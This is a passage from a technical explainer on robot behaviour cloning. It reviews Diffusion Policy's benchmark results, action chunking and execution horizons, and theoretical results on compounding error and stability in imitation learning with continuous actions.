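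Diffusion Policy tested different execution horizons, meaning the number of actions the robot carries out before it predicts a new sequence. As the horizon grew, success rose at first and then fell because the robot became slow to react. A horizon of 8 actions was best for most of the tasks tested.

Yuan (2024), in *Unpacking the Individual Components of Diffusion Policy*, repeated a simpler form of this test on eight other simulated tasks. Executing eight actions instead of one raised the success rate on seven of them, for example from 55 to 80 per cent when inserting a peg with 3 millimetres of clearance. On a hammering task with a robot hand, executing one action succeeded more often (27 per cent compared with 17), which Yuan attributes to the need for quick feedback.

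The number of actions predicted had a separate effect. When Yuan made the robot execute every action it predicted instead of only the first part of the sequence, success fell on six of the eight tasks. The sharpest fall, from 64 to 11 per cent, was on a task in which the hand has to carry an object.

### Positions or velocities

How actions are defined also affects how errors accumulate. Under position control, each action is a target pose for the gripper. Under velocity control, as Chi and colleagues set it up, each action is the change from the previous target. If the network's output is 1 millimetre too far to the left at each of eight steps, the gripper ends 1 millimetre off under position control but 8 millimetres off under velocity control, where the errors add up.

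Most behaviour cloning at the time used velocity control, but Chi and colleagues found to their surprise that Diffusion Policy performed better in simulation with position control, while LSTM-GMM and BeT performed worse. They offer two explanations, both of which they call speculative. One is that position control suffers less from compounding error, which makes it better suited to long action sequences. The other is that multimodality is more pronounced in positions than in velocities, and diffusion handles it better than the earlier methods do. Velocity control also lost more performance when they added delay, which supports the first explanation.

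The finding has exceptions. The transformer version of Diffusion Policy used velocity control for Block Push. On the physical Push-T task, LSTM-GMM succeeded in 4 of 20 trials with position control and 2 of 20 with velocity control, though the difference is too small to mean much.

### The benchmark results

The 2023 conference paper covers 12 tasks from four benchmarks, and the 2024 journal version covers 15. Five of the eight simulated tasks come from Robomimic, a collection of tasks with human demonstrations. The others are Push-T, Block Push, and Franka Kitchen, where a robot has to operate several kitchen objects in any order. Chi and colleagues trained each policy three times and averaged the scores of the last ten saved versions of the network from each run. They tested each version from 50 starting positions, except on the Robomimic tasks, where a bug limited the tests to 22 for every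 method.

The table below shows some of these averages. "State" means the policy received exact object positions instead of images. The Push-T score is the share of the target area covered, and the other scores are success rates.

| Task and input | Best earlier method (%) | Diffusion, convolutional (%) | Diffusion, transformer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift, state | 96 | 98 | 100 |
| Square, images | 59 | 92 | 90 |
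| Transport with two arms, images | 62 | 93 | 81 |
| Tool Hang, state | 31 | 30 | 87 |
| Tool Hang, images | 49 | 73 | 47 |
| Push-T, images | 64 | 84 | 66 |
| Block Push, both blocks, state | 71 | 11 | 94 |
| Kitchen, four or more objects, state | 44 | 99 | 96 |

Chi and colleagues report an average improvement of 46.9 per cent, which is a relative gain, not a difference in percentage points. For each column of their simulation tables, they subtracted the best score of any earlier method from the best score of either version of Diffusion Policy, then divided the difference by the earlier method's score. The rise from 31 to 87 on Tool Hang therefore counts as a gain of 181 per cent, and the rise from 96 to 100 on Lift counts as 4 per cent. The average excludes the recordings from demonstrators of mixed skill and all the physical tasks, which is why it is the same in both versions of the paper.

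Applying the formula to the averages in the tables gives about 40 per cent, and the source of the discrepancy is unclear. The mean difference in those columns is about 20 percentage points. More than two-fifths of the total relative gain comes from two columns, Tool Hang with state input and the hardest Kitchen measure. Taking the better of two versions for each column also helps Diffusion Policy, because neither version was better in every column. The gain is still large and appears in almost every column.

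### Push-T and other tasks on physical robots

In the physical version of Push-T, a robot arm must use a round tool to slide a T-shaped block onto a target, then move the tool to an end zone. A practised operator recorded 136 demonstrations. Every method had 12 hours of training and 20 attempts from the same set of starting positions. An attempt succeeded if the block overlapped the target at least as much as in the worst human demonstration.

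Diffusion Policy succeeded in 19 of the 20 attempts, compared with 4 for the better version of LSTM-GMM and none for IBC. It took 23 seconds on average, close to the operator's 20. LSTM-GMM got stuck near the block in 8 attempts, and IBC left the block too early in 6. Chi and colleagues had kept the pauses in the recordings because the task required them, and they believe the pauses contributed to both kinds of failure.

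The choice of network also made a large difference here. The transformer version of Diffusion Policy succeeded 13 times. The convolutional version succeeded 16 times with R3M, an image network pretrained for robot manipulation, but only 3 times with one pretrained on ordinary photographs.

The evidence on disturbances comes from one additional episode, in which the experimenters interfered three times:

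- Someone waved a hand in front of the front camera for three seconds. The arm jittered but kept pushing the block into place.
- Someone shifted the block while the robot was making final adjustments. The robot changed course and pushed from the opposite side.
- Someone moved the block after the robot had finished and was on its way to the end zone. The robot turned back and put the block in place again.

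Chi and colleagues say that no demonstration contained the last behaviour, and suggest that the policy may be able to produce new behaviour in response to unfamiliar observations. A policy that suffered badly from compounding error would probably have failed this test. But the test was a single episode with no success count, and the earlier methods did not face the same disturbances. The demonstrations may also have helped, because the operator varied the starting positions by pushing or tossing the block onto the table, so a shifted block may have looked much like an ordinary start. The robot executed 6 actions at a time in this task, so it could respond to a shift within roughly 0.6 seconds plus computing time.

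On the other physical tasks the gap between methods was even wider. Diffusion Policy turned a mug upside down with its handle to the left in 90 per cent of 20 trials, while LSTM-GMM, trained on a subset of the data, never did. Diffusion Policy poured sauce in 79 per cent of attempts and spread it in all of them, while LSTM-GMM failed every time at both. In the pouring task, the robot has to hold the ladle still while it fills. LSTM-GMM never lifted the ladle again in 15 of 20 trials, probably because its memory was too short to distinguish the end of the wait from the beginning.

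Diffusion Policy was also tested on three two-armed tasks, with no other method for comparison. It succeeded in 55 per cent of 20 trials at using a hand-cranked egg beater, and in 75 per cent of trials each at unrolling a mat and folding a shirt. With the mat, it sometimes missed the first grasp and then repeated the same failed movement. It therefore did not always recover from its own mistakes, though it had recovered after a block was shifted.

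### What else differed between the methods

These results show that Diffusion Policy worked better than the systems available in 2023, but not how much of the improvement came from diffusion, because several other things changed at the same time.

The largest uncontrolled difference between LSTM-GMM and Diffusion Policy is the network. LSTM-GMM uses a recurrent network, while Diffusion Policy uses a convolutional network or a transformer. This difference could matter a lot. In the table above, two diffusion policies with different networks scored 30 and 87 per cent on Tool Hang with state input, and the lower score is no better than LSTM-GMM's. On Block Push, the two scored 11 and 94 per cent.

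Yuan kept the diffusion method but replaced its convolutional network with a multilayer perceptron, a simpler network with no built-in treatment of sequences. Success fell from 80 to 21 per cent at peg insertion and from 64 to 7 per cent in the carrying task, but stayed at 99 per cent in an easy stacking task. Chi and colleagues had used the observation to rescale the network's internal signals. Feeding it in directly with the noisy actions instead lowered success at peg insertion from 80 to 44 per cent.

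Diffusion Policy also produced whole action sequences, while the earlier methods chose actions one step at a time. Zhao and colleagues had found that simple methods improved markedly when they predicted chunks, so some of the gap may be due to chunking alone. In simulation, Diffusion Policy used mostly position control, while the earlier methods used velocity control. Giving each method the setting that suits it best is a fair way to compare complete systems, but it makes the cause of a difference harder to identify.

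Finally, all three earlier methods could represent more than one good action, at least in principle. An ordinary regression policy can't, so it may average steering left and steering right into a collision. Because the comparison didn't include such a policy, beating the earlier methods is not direct evidence for the multimodality argument. A direct test would train the same network on the same chunks twice, once with a regression loss and once with diffusion or flow matching. Pan and colleagues ran this test on 28 benchmarks to find out whether multimodality explains the gains. They attribute the apparent superiority of generative policies in earlier work to "architectural asymmetry".

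## A stable system in which simple imitators fail exponentially

The multimodality argument applies only when demonstrators do different things in the same situation. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) studies a demonstrator that always responds to a state in the same way and whose actions change smoothly with the state. The recordings contain no noise, and the effects of any disturbance die out quickly. The paper proves that a policy trained on such recordings can still have an execution error exponentially larger than its on-expert error.

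### Why discrete actions look safe

The quadratic bound is mild compared with exponential growth in error. When the actions are discrete, such as chess moves or words in a sentence, the bound can even be linear in the length of the task.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, or log-loss, which trains a policy to give the recorded actions a high probability. Suppose the learner has n recordings and chooses from a set Π of candidate policies that includes the demonstrator's own. If the demonstrator is deterministic and follows the same rule at every step, and an episode earns a total reward between 0 and R, the learned policy falls short of the demonstrator by at most a constant times

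R × log|Π| / n,

where |Π| is the number of candidates. The task length H does not appear, whereas the older analysis has an extra factor of H. Take log|Π| = 20, n = 1,000 and a reward of up to 1 for each of 200 steps, so that R = 200. Ignoring constants, the new bound allows a loss of 4. The older one allows a loss of 800, which is more than the whole reward.

The episode length H drops out because a single disagreement rules out a candidate. A candidate that departs from the demonstrator somewhere in 1 per cent of episodes has about a 0.004 per cent chance of agreeing with all of 1,000 recordings, whether an episode has 20 steps or 2,000. The remaining candidates therefore match the demonstrator exactly at every step of nearly every episode.

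A learner cannot match joint angles exactly, and the statistical distance that Foster and colleagues use counts 10.001 degrees as just as wrong as 90 when the demonstrator commands 10. Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate the problem with functions on the interval from 0 to 1 that never change faster than their input. From n exact samples, a learner can come within about 1/n of such a function, but at a new point it still misses the exact value every time. The discrete guarantees therefore give no useful bound for a deterministic demonstrator with continuous actions. The learner's success depends on how the physical system responds to small errors.

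### What counts as stable

Let x_t be the state at step t, u_t the action, and f the dynamics, the rule that gives the next state: x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t). The system is exponentially incrementally input-to-state stable if there are constants C ≥ 1 and ρ between 0 and 1 such that any two runs, with states x and x′ and actions u and u′, satisfy

‖x_{t+1} − x′_{t+1}‖ ≤ Cρ^t ‖x_1 − x′_1‖ + Σ_{k=1}^{t} Cρ^{t−k} ‖u_k − u′_k‖.

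The left side is the gap between the two runs. The first term on the right is what remains of the gap in their starting points, and the sum is what remains of every difference in their actions. Because ρ is below 1, older differences count for less.

The system x_{t+1} = 0.9x_t + u_t satisfies this with C = 1 and ρ = 0.9. If one action is 1 millimetre off, the next state is 1 millimetre off, and that error shrinks by 10% per step, to 0.12 millimetres after twenty more steps. If every action is 1 millimetre off, the state is never more than 10 millimetres off.

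This is called open-loop stability because it compares action sequences regardless of how they were chosen. A policy chooses actions based on the state, which can make a stable system unstable. The policy u = 0.2x turns the example into x_{t+1} = 1.1x_t, and a 1-millimetre error grows to 117 millimetres in 50 steps. The policy u = −0.4x gives x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t, and errors shrink faster than before. A policy and a system are closed-loop stable if the formula still holds when the policy chooses the actions and u stands for any disturbance added to them.

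Simchowitz and colleagues assume that the system is stable both on its own and with the demonstrator in control. They show that if the learned policy also kept the system stable, its execution error would be at most C(2 + L)/(1 − ρ) times its on-expert error, where L is the most that the policy's action changes per unit of change in the state. For the policy u = −0.4x, this factor is 4.8, however long the task. Errors can therefore grow exponentially only if the learned policy makes the system unstable, and the proof shows how training on good recordings can produce such a policy.

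### Two systems with the same recordings

The proof centers on a pair of systems with two state coordinates, p and q, and two action components, u₁ and u₂. The construction has an adjustable parameter, μ, set to 1/4 here.

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Next p | 1.25p + 0.375q + u₁ | −0.9375p + 0.375q + u₁ |
| Next q | −0.375p + 0.5q + u₂ | 0.5q + u₂ |
| Demonstrator's u₁ | −1.25p − 0.375q | 0.9375p − 0.375q |
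| Demonstrator's u₂ | 0.375p | 0 |

Without any action, both systems settle back to p = q = 0. Each system's own demonstrator brings p to zero in one step and halves q at every step.

Suppose that every recording starts with p = 0. From q = 0.8, both demonstrators command u₁ = −0.3 and u₂ = 0, and both systems move to q = 0.4. Then both command u₁ = −0.15 and reach q = 0.2, and so on. The recordings are identical, so no learner can determine from them which system it will control.

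The demonstrators differ only in how they would respond if p were not zero. Demonstrator 1 pushes against p, while demonstrator 2 pushes in the same direction as p, because system 2 flips the sign of p at each step. If either demonstrator controlled the other's system, the magnitude of p would grow by a factor of about 2.19 at every step.

A smooth policy is almost linear close to p = q = 0, so a learner that copies the recordings there learns u₁ ≈ a × p − 0.375q. The recordings determine the coefficient of q but not a. In system 1 the policy multiplies p by 1.25 + a at each step, so errors shrink only if a lies between −2.25 and −0.25. In system 2 it multiplies p by a − 0.9375, so a must lie between −0.0625 and 1.9375. These ranges do not overlap, so whatever a the learner picks, errors grow in at least one of the systems. The best compromise, a ≈ −0.16, makes errors grow by a factor of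 about 1.094 per step in both.

The table follows an error of 1 millimetre in p.

| Steps after the error | Other system's demonstrator (mm) | Best compromise (mm) | No action, system 1 (mm) | No action, system 2 (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 1.09 | 1.25 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 1.20 | 1.42 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 1.31 | 1.53 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 50 | 1.57 | 1.61 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 2,509 | 2.45 | 1.39 | 0.52 |

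After 50 steps, the best compromise has an error of 88 millimetres, while a robot that takes no action has an error below 0.05 millimetres in either system.

System 1 is stable without control only because its coordinates interact. A positive p pushes q down, and a negative q pulls p back. The demonstrator's −0.375q term cancels that pull, which is harmless because the demonstrator also removes p directly. The learner copies the cancellation without learning to remove p, so p no longer recovers. Applying no control would keep the learner stable, but its actions would then be wrong on the recorded states, by 0.3 when q = 0.8.

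The full construction also needs a way to make p nonzero. Half of the episodes start in a separate region, where the right first action is a curved function g of further state coordinates. The demonstrator computes g exactly and arrives at p = 0, but the learner's estimate of g is slightly off, so it starts its second step with a small nonzero p, which appears in no recording. g must be curved because a learner could recover a linear function exactly from enough noiseless recordings.

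### The exponential lower bound

Write ε_n = n^(−s/k) for the error with which n recordings allow a learner to estimate g, where k is the number of inputs to g and s measures how smooth it is. Theorem 1 describes a family of such systems, all smooth, stable on their own and stable with their demonstrators. For this family, there is a learning method with an on-expert error of at most C₁ε_n. But for any method that returns a simple policy, at least one system in the family gives an expected execution error of at least

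C₂ × min(1.05^H × ε_n, 1/(ML²)).

C₁ and C₂ are constants that do not depend on n or H. The factor 1.05^H is about 130 at H = 100 and about 17,000 at H = 200. More recordings reduce ε_n, but if s/k = 1/2, ε_n halves each time the number of recordings quadruples, so offsetting the factor at H = 100 takes about 17,000 times as many recordings.

In the cap 1/(ML²), M limits how sharply the policy's response can bend. The cap exists because a policy can avoid the instability by departing from the demonstrator's actions on the recorded states, which causes an error of about this size.

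A policy is simple if it meets three conditions:

- Its action depends only on the present state, not on the past or on the time.
- Its average action changes smoothly with the state, within the limits L and M.
- Any randomness is spread around that average in the same way in every state.

A smooth regression network that outputs one action per step counts as simple, even with Gaussian noise of fixed width added to its output. The theorem restricts only the form of the finished policy, so it covers both behaviour cloning and offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recorded rewards as well as recorded actions. Longer recordings do not help, nor does knowing the cost function or the distribution of starting states. Theorem 2 shows that errors of this size occur with at least a fixed probability, so the result does not depend on rare accidents.

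The learner does not know the dynamics. If it knew which system it faced, it could consider only policies that keep that system stable.

### Policies that are not simple

Each of the three conditions matters, as an even smaller example shows. Suppose p_{t+1} = ±1.1p_t + u_t, where the sign is fixed but unknown. The action −1.1p brings p to zero if the sign is plus, and +1.1p does so if it is minus. A wrong guess multiplies p by 2.2. Any smooth deterministic policy multiplies small errors by at least 1.1 per step for one of the signs, so an error of 0.001 reaches 1 after about 73 steps. Simchowitz and colleagues describe several policies that do better:

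- Alternate between the two actions. The second guess must be right if the first was wrong, so p is zero after two steps. This policy depends on the time.
- Watch how p responds to the first action and work out the sign from it. This policy depends on the past.
- Choose the action according to how far p is from zero, with the choice switching from one band of distances to the next. A wrong guess soon carries p into a band where the policy makes the opposite choice. This policy is not smooth.
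- Toss a coin at every step. The size of this policy's randomness depends on p, so it is not spread in the same way in every state.

After t steps, the coin-tossing policy has only a 1 in 2^t chance of still being away from zero, but in that case the error has grown by a factor of 2.2^t. If the loss from an error is capped at 1, an initial error of 0.001 leads to an expected loss of at most about 0.002 at any step, however long the task.

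Theorem 3 covers policies of this last kind, whose average action is smooth but whose randomness may vary with the state. A technical condition excludes randomness that consists of very rare, very large deviations. On the same family of systems, execution error still grows as 1.05^H, but the theorem guarantees this growth only until the error reaches ε_n raised to a power slightly below 1. As recordings accumulate, execution error may therefore fall more slowly than on-expert error, but the theorem no longer guarantees that it reaches a fixed level. The theorem's error measure also gives extra weight to rare bad episodes.

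Diffusion policies belong here because their randomness can vary from state to state. One possible reason for their success is therefore that they handle their own errors better, even when the demonstrator has only one way of doing the task. But diffusion training does not teach a policy to alternate between actions or choose randomly after it drifts, because the demonstrations contain no drift.

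Another idea is to make the actions discrete again, as many robot models do by dividing each action's range into bins and predicting the bin, so that exact matches are possible. Simchowitz and colleagues warn that the rounding error can itself compound exponentially. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) gives conditions under which it does not. If the system is stable, the demonstrator acts with some randomness, and the action probabilities change smoothly with the state, log-loss training on binned actions gives a loss that grows with H² times the rounding error.

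For deterministic demonstrators they need a stricter condition, that the demonstrator's actions respond only weakly to the state, relative to how strongly the state responds to actions. In system 1 above, the action would have to change by less than about 0.02 per unit of change in the state. Demonstrator 1's action changes by about 1.3, so the two results do not conflict. Cao and Xie also show that the type of rounding matters. Some schemes that learn their own set of discrete actions have a tiny rounding error on the demonstrator's states but still lead to a large loss when the robot runs.

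### Unstable systems and well-spread recordings

Compounding error is worse in systems that are unstable without the demonstrator, such as a pole balanced on a fingertip. Theorem 4 gives a family of such systems in which every method that learns from demonstrations alone has an expected execution error of at least C₂ × min(2^H × ε_n, 1). This holds even for policies that are random, jerky or able to remember the whole episode. At this rate, an error of 0.001 grows about a thousandfold in ten steps.

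These systems stretch the state at every step and turn it in a direction the learner cannot know. In a space with many dimensions, any guess at the direction is almost certainly nearly perpendicular to the right one, so the action cancels almost none of the growth. The number of dimensions needed grows slowly with task length and is at least 43 for a task of 100 steps. Alternating works in the one-dimensional example because there are only two possibilities to try.

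Theorem 5 goes the other way and shows when plain behaviour cloning is enough. It requires well-spread recordings: the states that the demonstrator visits must form a cloud whose density changes gradually, with few states near its edge. The demonstrator must keep the system stable, but the system need not be stable on its own. If the on-expert error is small enough, the execution error is at most a constant times

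H × d × C²/(1 − ρ)² × (on-expert error + √e),

where d is the number of state dimensions and e is the share of states near the edge of the cloud. The growth with H is only linear. The stability factor C²/(1 − ρ)² is 4 for C = 1 and ρ = 0.5, and 100 for ρ = 0.9.

Spread in the demonstrated states helps because a smooth policy that matches the demonstrator across them must also respond to small deviations as the demonstrator does. In the two-system example, the recordings lie on a line with p = 0. With even a narrow spread in p, the learner could see whether the demonstrator pushes against p or with it, and so infer the value of a.

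If a demonstrator always acts the same way, this spread has to come from varied starting positions or from outside disturbances, such as noise deliberately injected while the demonstrator works. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) starts from the lower bound and analyses noise injection and action chunking as remedies.

### The simulation

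Simchowitz and colleagues ran their construction in a four-dimensional simulation, with system 1 as the linear part and μ = 1/8 instead of 1/4 to slow the growth of errors. They trained each policy on 8,192 recordings in five separate runs, and tested each run from 16 starting states for up to 32 steps. They measured error as the largest value of p so far, which the demonstrator keeps at zero. They compared a regression network trained with squared error, Diffusion Policy with one action at a time, and Diffusion Policy with longer chunks, including chunks of 4 and 8 actions executed in open loop.

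The regression policy's error compounded heavily. Diffusion Policy did better with single actions and better still with action chunks, where its error did not grow exponentially. Simchowitz and colleagues attribute this to the system being stable while each chunk runs.

Doing nothing and sending random actions both beat every learned policy. Both had larger errors at first because they got the opening action wrong, but the system then damped those errors instead of amplifying them. A robot that does nothing is useless, and it scores well here only because the cost measures drift in p and not whether the actions match the demonstrator's.

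During training, the regression policy's error on held-out recordings kept falling while its performance in execution worsened. A policy with a lower validation loss can therefore perform worse on the robot, as Kang also found when choosing among saved versions of ACT. Relatedly, *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (2023) reports that versions of a policy saved close together in training earn very different rewards, and links this to unstable feedback between the policy and the system.

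The simulation illustrates the theorem but is weak evidence about diffusion and chunking in general. The regression and diffusion policies used different networks and training settings, so the gap between them may not be due to diffusion alone. The comparison between chunk lengths is less confounded. The simulation also tested only one of the two systems, although the theorem's difficulty is that the learner doesn't know which one it faces. It ran for only 32 steps, over which a policy that ignored p would multiply an error by about 43. In the published abstract, Simchowitz and colleagues call their evidence for these policies "preliminary".

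### Ordinary robot tasks

The theorem is a worst-case result, so it proves failure for at least one family of systems. Smoothness, stability and a consistent demonstrator therefore cannot guarantee that a single-step regression policy will work without a further assumption, for example about the recordings. The theorem does not estimate how often real tasks resemble its construction, which requires two systems that need opposite corrections and recordings that show neither correction. Human recordings usually contain some wobble, though perhaps too little in the directions that matter.

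One experiment with continuous actions shows no such growth. Foster and colleagues used log-loss behaviour cloning to train policies to control Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, in episodes of different lengths. The demonstrator was a policy trained by reinforcement learning. With rewards scaled to make the episodes comparable, the reward gap between learner and demonstrator did not widen as episodes became longer.

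It is also unclear how well the stability assumption fits manipulation. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* tests it on 12 simulated tasks by slightly changing one recorded action, replaying the rest unchanged, and measuring whether the gap from the original run grows or shrinks. Over 24 steps, the gap clearly shrank in at most 5.5 per cent of the demonstrators' states on any task, and clearly grew in 3 to 31 per cent, depending on the task. In the remaining states, it usually changed by less than a factor of two, or the direction was too uncertain to determine.

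Over the first eight steps, however, the gap clearly grew in 40 to 85 per cent of states. Errors typically grow quickly at first and then level off. In these tasks, then, the gap neither shrinks steadily, as the theorem assumes for a system left alone, nor grows without limit. It also seldom clearly shrank when a trained policy chose a new action at every step after the disturbance.

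## Why executing chunks can stabilise a robot, and the Tool Hang test

The exponential lower bound for stable systems covers policies that choose every action from the present state. But when a robot executes chunks, the eighth action of a chunk depends on the state seven steps earlier. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2026) prove in *Action Chunking and Data Augmentation Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that this difference can remove the exponential growth in error. The paper is the published version of *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, and Max Simchowitz, who led the work on the lower bound, co-wrote it.

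### How less feedback can mean smaller errors

The two systems from the previous section are a small example of the effect. Their recordings are identical and show the right response to the coordinate q but not to p. Suppose a policy ignores p and copies the recorded response to q, so that u₁ = −0.375q and u₂ = 0. An error in p then shrinks by about 6 per cent a step in system 2, but grows by 25 per cent a step in system 1 if the policy chooses a new action at every step.

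System 1 would correct the error on its own because q pulls on p, but a policy that receives every new value of q cancels this pull. A policy that computes a whole chunk from one observation cannot react to the change in q, so the pull continues until the next prediction. The table tracks a 1-millimetre error in p in system 1.

| Actions executed per prediction | Error in p after one chunk (mm) | Error in p after 48 steps (mm) |
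|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | about 45,000 |
| 4 | 1.59 | 263 |
| 8 | 1.52 | 12.4 |
| 16 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| 24 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

With 16 or more actions per chunk, the same policy keeps p under control in both systems, even though the learner still cannot distinguish between them. Within each chunk, the error rises to about 1.6 millimetres after five steps and then falls. A chunk of four actions ends near this peak, so each new chunk starts with a larger error than the last.

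Zhang and colleagues tested a six-dimensional version of system 1 using 100 recordings of 64 steps each. They trained networks to predict chunks of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 actions, and every network fitted the recordings almost perfectly, with a training error of at most one in a million. When the single-action policy ran by itself, its error still grew exponentially, and longer chunks curbed this growth.

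### The proof

To turn this into a general result, Zhang and colleagues treat a chunk as a plan. A rule π̂ picks an action for the current state, an internal model f̂ predicts the next state, the rule picks an action for that predicted state, and so on for n actions. The network need not contain such a model explicitly, but its chunks must be ones that some pair of π̂ and f̂ could produce. The proof assumes that:

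- the real dynamics f are open-loop stable, with the constants C and ρ defined in the previous section;
- π̂ and f̂ together are also stable, so that plans made from slightly different states converge;
- π̂ changes its action by at most L per unit of change in the state.

The internal model may be badly wrong about the real physics, and π̂ doesn't have to resemble the demonstrator. In the example above, the policy's chunks are right for system 2, but they also work in system 1.

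Now compare two runs of the same policy that are a distance D apart when a chunk begins. The open-loop stability of the real system reduces this initial gap to at most CρⁿD by the end of the chunk. The two runs also receive different actions, because the policy made its plans from different states. After s steps the planned states are at most Cρˢ D apart, so the planned actions differ by at most LCρˢ D. The real system then has n − 1 − s steps in which to shrink the effect of that difference, which multiplies it by at most Cρⁿ⁻¹⁻ˢ. Each of the n actions therefore adds at most LC²ρⁿ⁻¹D. Altogether,

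gap at the end of the chunk ≤ (1 + L) × C² × n × ρⁿ⁻¹ × D.

As n increases, the factor n grows linearly while ρⁿ⁻¹ shrinks exponentially, so the product eventually falls below 1. Once n is that large, the gap is smaller at the end of each chunk than at its start.

With C = 1, ρ = 0.8 and L = 1, the required chunk length n is 17 steps. It rises to 27 if the policy responds ten times as strongly to the state (L = 10), and to 38 at L = 100. The length grows logarithmically with L, so each tenfold increase adds only about ten steps. It depends much more on ρ. With L = 1, it is 44 steps at ρ = 0.9 and 726 at ρ = 0.99.

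Proposition 3.1 asks for slightly more, namely that errors shrink by a factor of √ρ per step on average. It holds if

n > log(poly(L, C)) / log(1/ρ),

where poly(L, C) is a polynomial in L and C. In the case with n = 17, the inequality above reaches this faster rate at n = 42. These are lengths at which the proof works, and a particular robot may need much less.

Theorem 1 then limits the execution error. Zhang and colleagues measure it by adding up the squared differences between the learner's and the demonstrator's states and actions, with a cap of 1 per step. They show that

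execution error ≤ K × on-expert error,

where K depends on L, C and ρ but not on the length of the task. The lower bound for single-step policies, by contrast, contains a factor that grows exponentially with that length.

The on-expert error here is the error of the whole chunk. If later actions in the chunk are hard to predict, the right side grows, as it did in the horizon-reduction argument for ACT. Zhang and colleagues expect this increase to be small because the required chunks are short, but they do not prove it. Ordinary training also doesn't enforce the assumption that plans converge. In their experiments, they simply trained networks to output several actions, and the chunks still helped, which they attribute to the tendencies of the network architecture.

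### Executing the chunk on a stable system

The guarantee depends on how many of the predicted actions the robot executes before predicting again. If a policy predicts 16 actions but the robot executes only the first, each action depends only on the current state, so the lower bound for simple policies still applies. If chunking helped only by giving the network more to learn in training, this policy would benefit too.

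The system must also be stable during the chunk. If x_{t+1} = 1.1x_t + u_t, an error of 1 millimetre grows to 4.6 millimetres over 16 steps without feedback. A single-step policy with u = −0.5x would multiply the error by 0.6 at every step, so chunking does harm here.

Robot arms often get this stability from their motor controllers. Suppose the policy commands a position and a fast controller moves the gripper half of the remaining distance at each step:

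x_{t+1} = x_t + 0.5 × (u_t − x_t) = 0.5x_t + 0.5u_t.

If two grippers start 10 millimetres apart and receive the same position commands, and a controller halves each gripper's distance to its target at every step, the gap is 5 millimetres after one step and 0.04 after eight. The gap shrinks without the policy receiving new observations because the controller keeps measuring each gripper's position. If each command were a movement relative to the current position, the grippers would stay 10 millimetres apart. This agrees with Chi and colleagues' finding that Diffusion Policy, which executes chunks, did better with position control than with velocity control.

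A motor controller stabilises the arm but not the things it touches. If the gripper pushes a mug 5 millimetres to the side, the mug stays there. On their project page, Zhang and colleagues describe objects in most manipulation settings as at worst "marginally stable", meaning errors in their positions neither grow nor shrink. They still consider open-loop stability a reasonable assumption, since small errors in the gripper's position usually cause only small errors in the object's. But marginal stability means ρ = 1, and for that value the proof gives no finite chunk length.

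### The Tool Hang test

Zhang and colleagues tested the role of executing chunks on Tool Hang, a Robomimic task that needs a high-precision insertion. They wanted demonstrations without pauses, hidden memory or several equally good actions, so that none of these could explain a benefit from chunks.

They first trained a flow policy with position control on Robomimic's demonstrations, using exact object and robot states instead of images. A flow policy normally starts from random noise, but they always started this one from zeros, so it gave the same output for the same state. They then used this policy as the demonstrator and kept 100 successful episodes for one experiment and 50 for another.

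The learners used the same architecture as the demonstrator and also started from zeros. Zhang and colleagues trained separate networks to predict 4, 8, 16 or 32 actions. They tested each network at execution horizons ranging from one action to the full chunk. For each setting, they trained three networks and ran 50 attempts with each.

Executing slightly longer chunks greatly raised the success rate, regardless of the prediction horizon. Predicting more actions also helped somewhat, but the effect was weaker with only 50 demonstrations, and the network had difficulty with very long predictions. Success fell again when the robot executed too many actions before its next observation. At 20 commands a second, 32 actions take about a second and a half.

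The Tool Hang test separates the number of actions predicted from the number executed, which changed together in the ACT ablation. The robot gained more from executing additional actions than from predicting them, as the theory requires. The demonstrator gave one action for each state, so neither averaging between alternative actions nor human hesitation is an obvious explanation. Zhang and colleagues do not rule out either cause in other settings, and they accept that chunks help robots get through pauses recorded in demonstrations.

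The experiment is limited evidence for the stability mechanism because it covers one simulated task, and nobody measured whether errors died out during the chunks. Executing a chunk also means acting on older observations, and Lazzati and colleagues consider this the main source of the benefit. Researchers dispute the interpretation of the Tool Hang result, as the section on furniture assembly explains.

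A separate experiment shows that more data does not always make single-step policies work. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, wrote scripts that imitate the narrow, varied and non-Markovian movements of human demonstrators, and used a simulator to generate fresh demonstrations throughout training. On the two tasks they tested, flow policies that predicted and executed one action at a time failed almost completely, while policies with chunks of 25 actions did much better. This result is hard to attribute to stability, because the scripts were non-Markovian and a single-step policy could therefore fail even without compounding error. Tool Hang removes that complication, but with only 50 or 100 demonstrations.

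### Disturbing the demonstrator

Performance collapsed when Zhang and colleagues executed chunks on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged running robot with no position controllers to stabilise it. The lower bound for unstable systems also rules out any other method that learns only from the demonstrator's ordinary recordings, so the researchers changed the recordings.

In their procedure, a computer adds a small random disturbance to each of the demonstrator's actions before the robot executes it, but records the action the demonstrator intended. If the demonstrator commands 4.0 and the disturbance is 0.3, the robot executes 4.3 and the recording contains 4.0. The robot then ends up slightly out of position, and the next recorded action is the demonstrator's response.

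In the two-system example, a disturbance of 0.1 in u₁ makes p equal to 0.1. Demonstrator 1 then adds −0.125 to its usual command and demonstrator 2 adds +0.094. The recordings now differ, so the learner can infer the right response. Random disturbances also move the robot furthest in the directions in which errors grow most easily, so the recordings contain the most corrections where the learner needs them most.

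Storing the intended action keeps the noise out of the training target. Zhang and colleagues compared training on intended and noisy actions in HalfCheetah, using disturbances that changed each of six action components by about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. Policies trained on the noisy actions performed very badly, while those trained on the intended actions improved.

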